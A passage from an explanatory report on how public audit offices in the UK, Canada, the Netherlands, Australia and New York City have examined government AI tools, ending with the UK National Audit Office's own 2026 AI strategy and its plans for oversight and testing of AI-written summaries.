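| National Audit Office, 2025 | Interviews and demonstrations for 14 cases | Only the bodies' own unverified savings |
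| Auditor General of Canada, 2025 | Answers from a chatbot and call-centre staff | Yes, but with only six chatbot questions |
| New York City Comptroller, 2025 | MyCity chatbot and its records | Partly, by recalculating the city's accuracy rate |

Auditors have found the same weaknesses in countries with quite different laws. Public records of AI tools were incomplete in the Netherlands and the UK, and New York City had no complete internal inventory. Dutch and Australian agencies had not done assessments for most of the AI they were using, and they knew too little about how well their tools performed in use.

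Auditors can check paperwork, such as whether an ethics assessment exists, more easily than accuracy, because measuring an error rate requires them to establish the right answer in every sampled case. Chatbot accuracy is easier to test because auditors can ask questions with known answers, without the vendor's help. This probably explains why the audits that tested accuracy examined chatbots, even though fraud tools can do more harm.

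Governance audits are still worth doing, because an auditor can't sample decisions that nobody logged or test a tool that isn't on any list. But an agency may fill in the missing forms and close the recommendation without learning anything about its mistakes.

Auditors could measure the accuracy of invoice capture with little extra work by recording, for each payment in their yearly sample, whether software read the invoice, whether a person reviewed it, and whether any field was wrong. If an auditor samples 300 payments and finds errors in 2 of the 200 paid without review and 1 of the 100 that clerks reviewed, there are too few errors to compare the two groups. But pooling samples from 20 similar cities would give 4,000 unreviewed payments and 2,000 reviewed ones. Nobody seems to have published figures like these, but a state auditor who already visits many cities could collect them.

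### Auditors' own use of AI

Audit offices have started to use AI themselves, and that use also needs human oversight. *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) makes the National Audit Office's executive team accountable for AI, and an AI Governance Board reviews higher-risk and novel uses. Low-risk uses can spread faster within set limits. AI used in financial audits must also go through the existing quality and methodology checks. The office plans to train all staff in the basics of responsible use, and says that AI should support professional judgement rather than replace it.

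The strategy's measures of success include wider adoption of AI tools, more audits that use them and better cost efficiency. It also mentions improved quality, but doesn't include a measure of how often the tools make mistakes or how often staff catch them. The office would be right to criticise a department for leaving these out. It could test its own checks by, for instance, putting a known mistake in an AI-written summary of evidence and seeing whether the audit team notices before the summary reaches a draft.

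The auditors also plan to roll out Microsoft's Copilot, the main approved AI assistant in the departments they audit. If Copilot omits a penalty clause when summarising a contract for a department, an auditor who relies on Copilot's summary of the same contract instead of reading the original may miss the clause too.

The office's ability to audit other organisations' AI is still developing. Under the strategy, it expects to have only a small number of case studies in 2026–27 and to make auditing AI fully routine between 2030 and 2035. Finance offices buying these tools now will therefore have to do much of the testing themselves.
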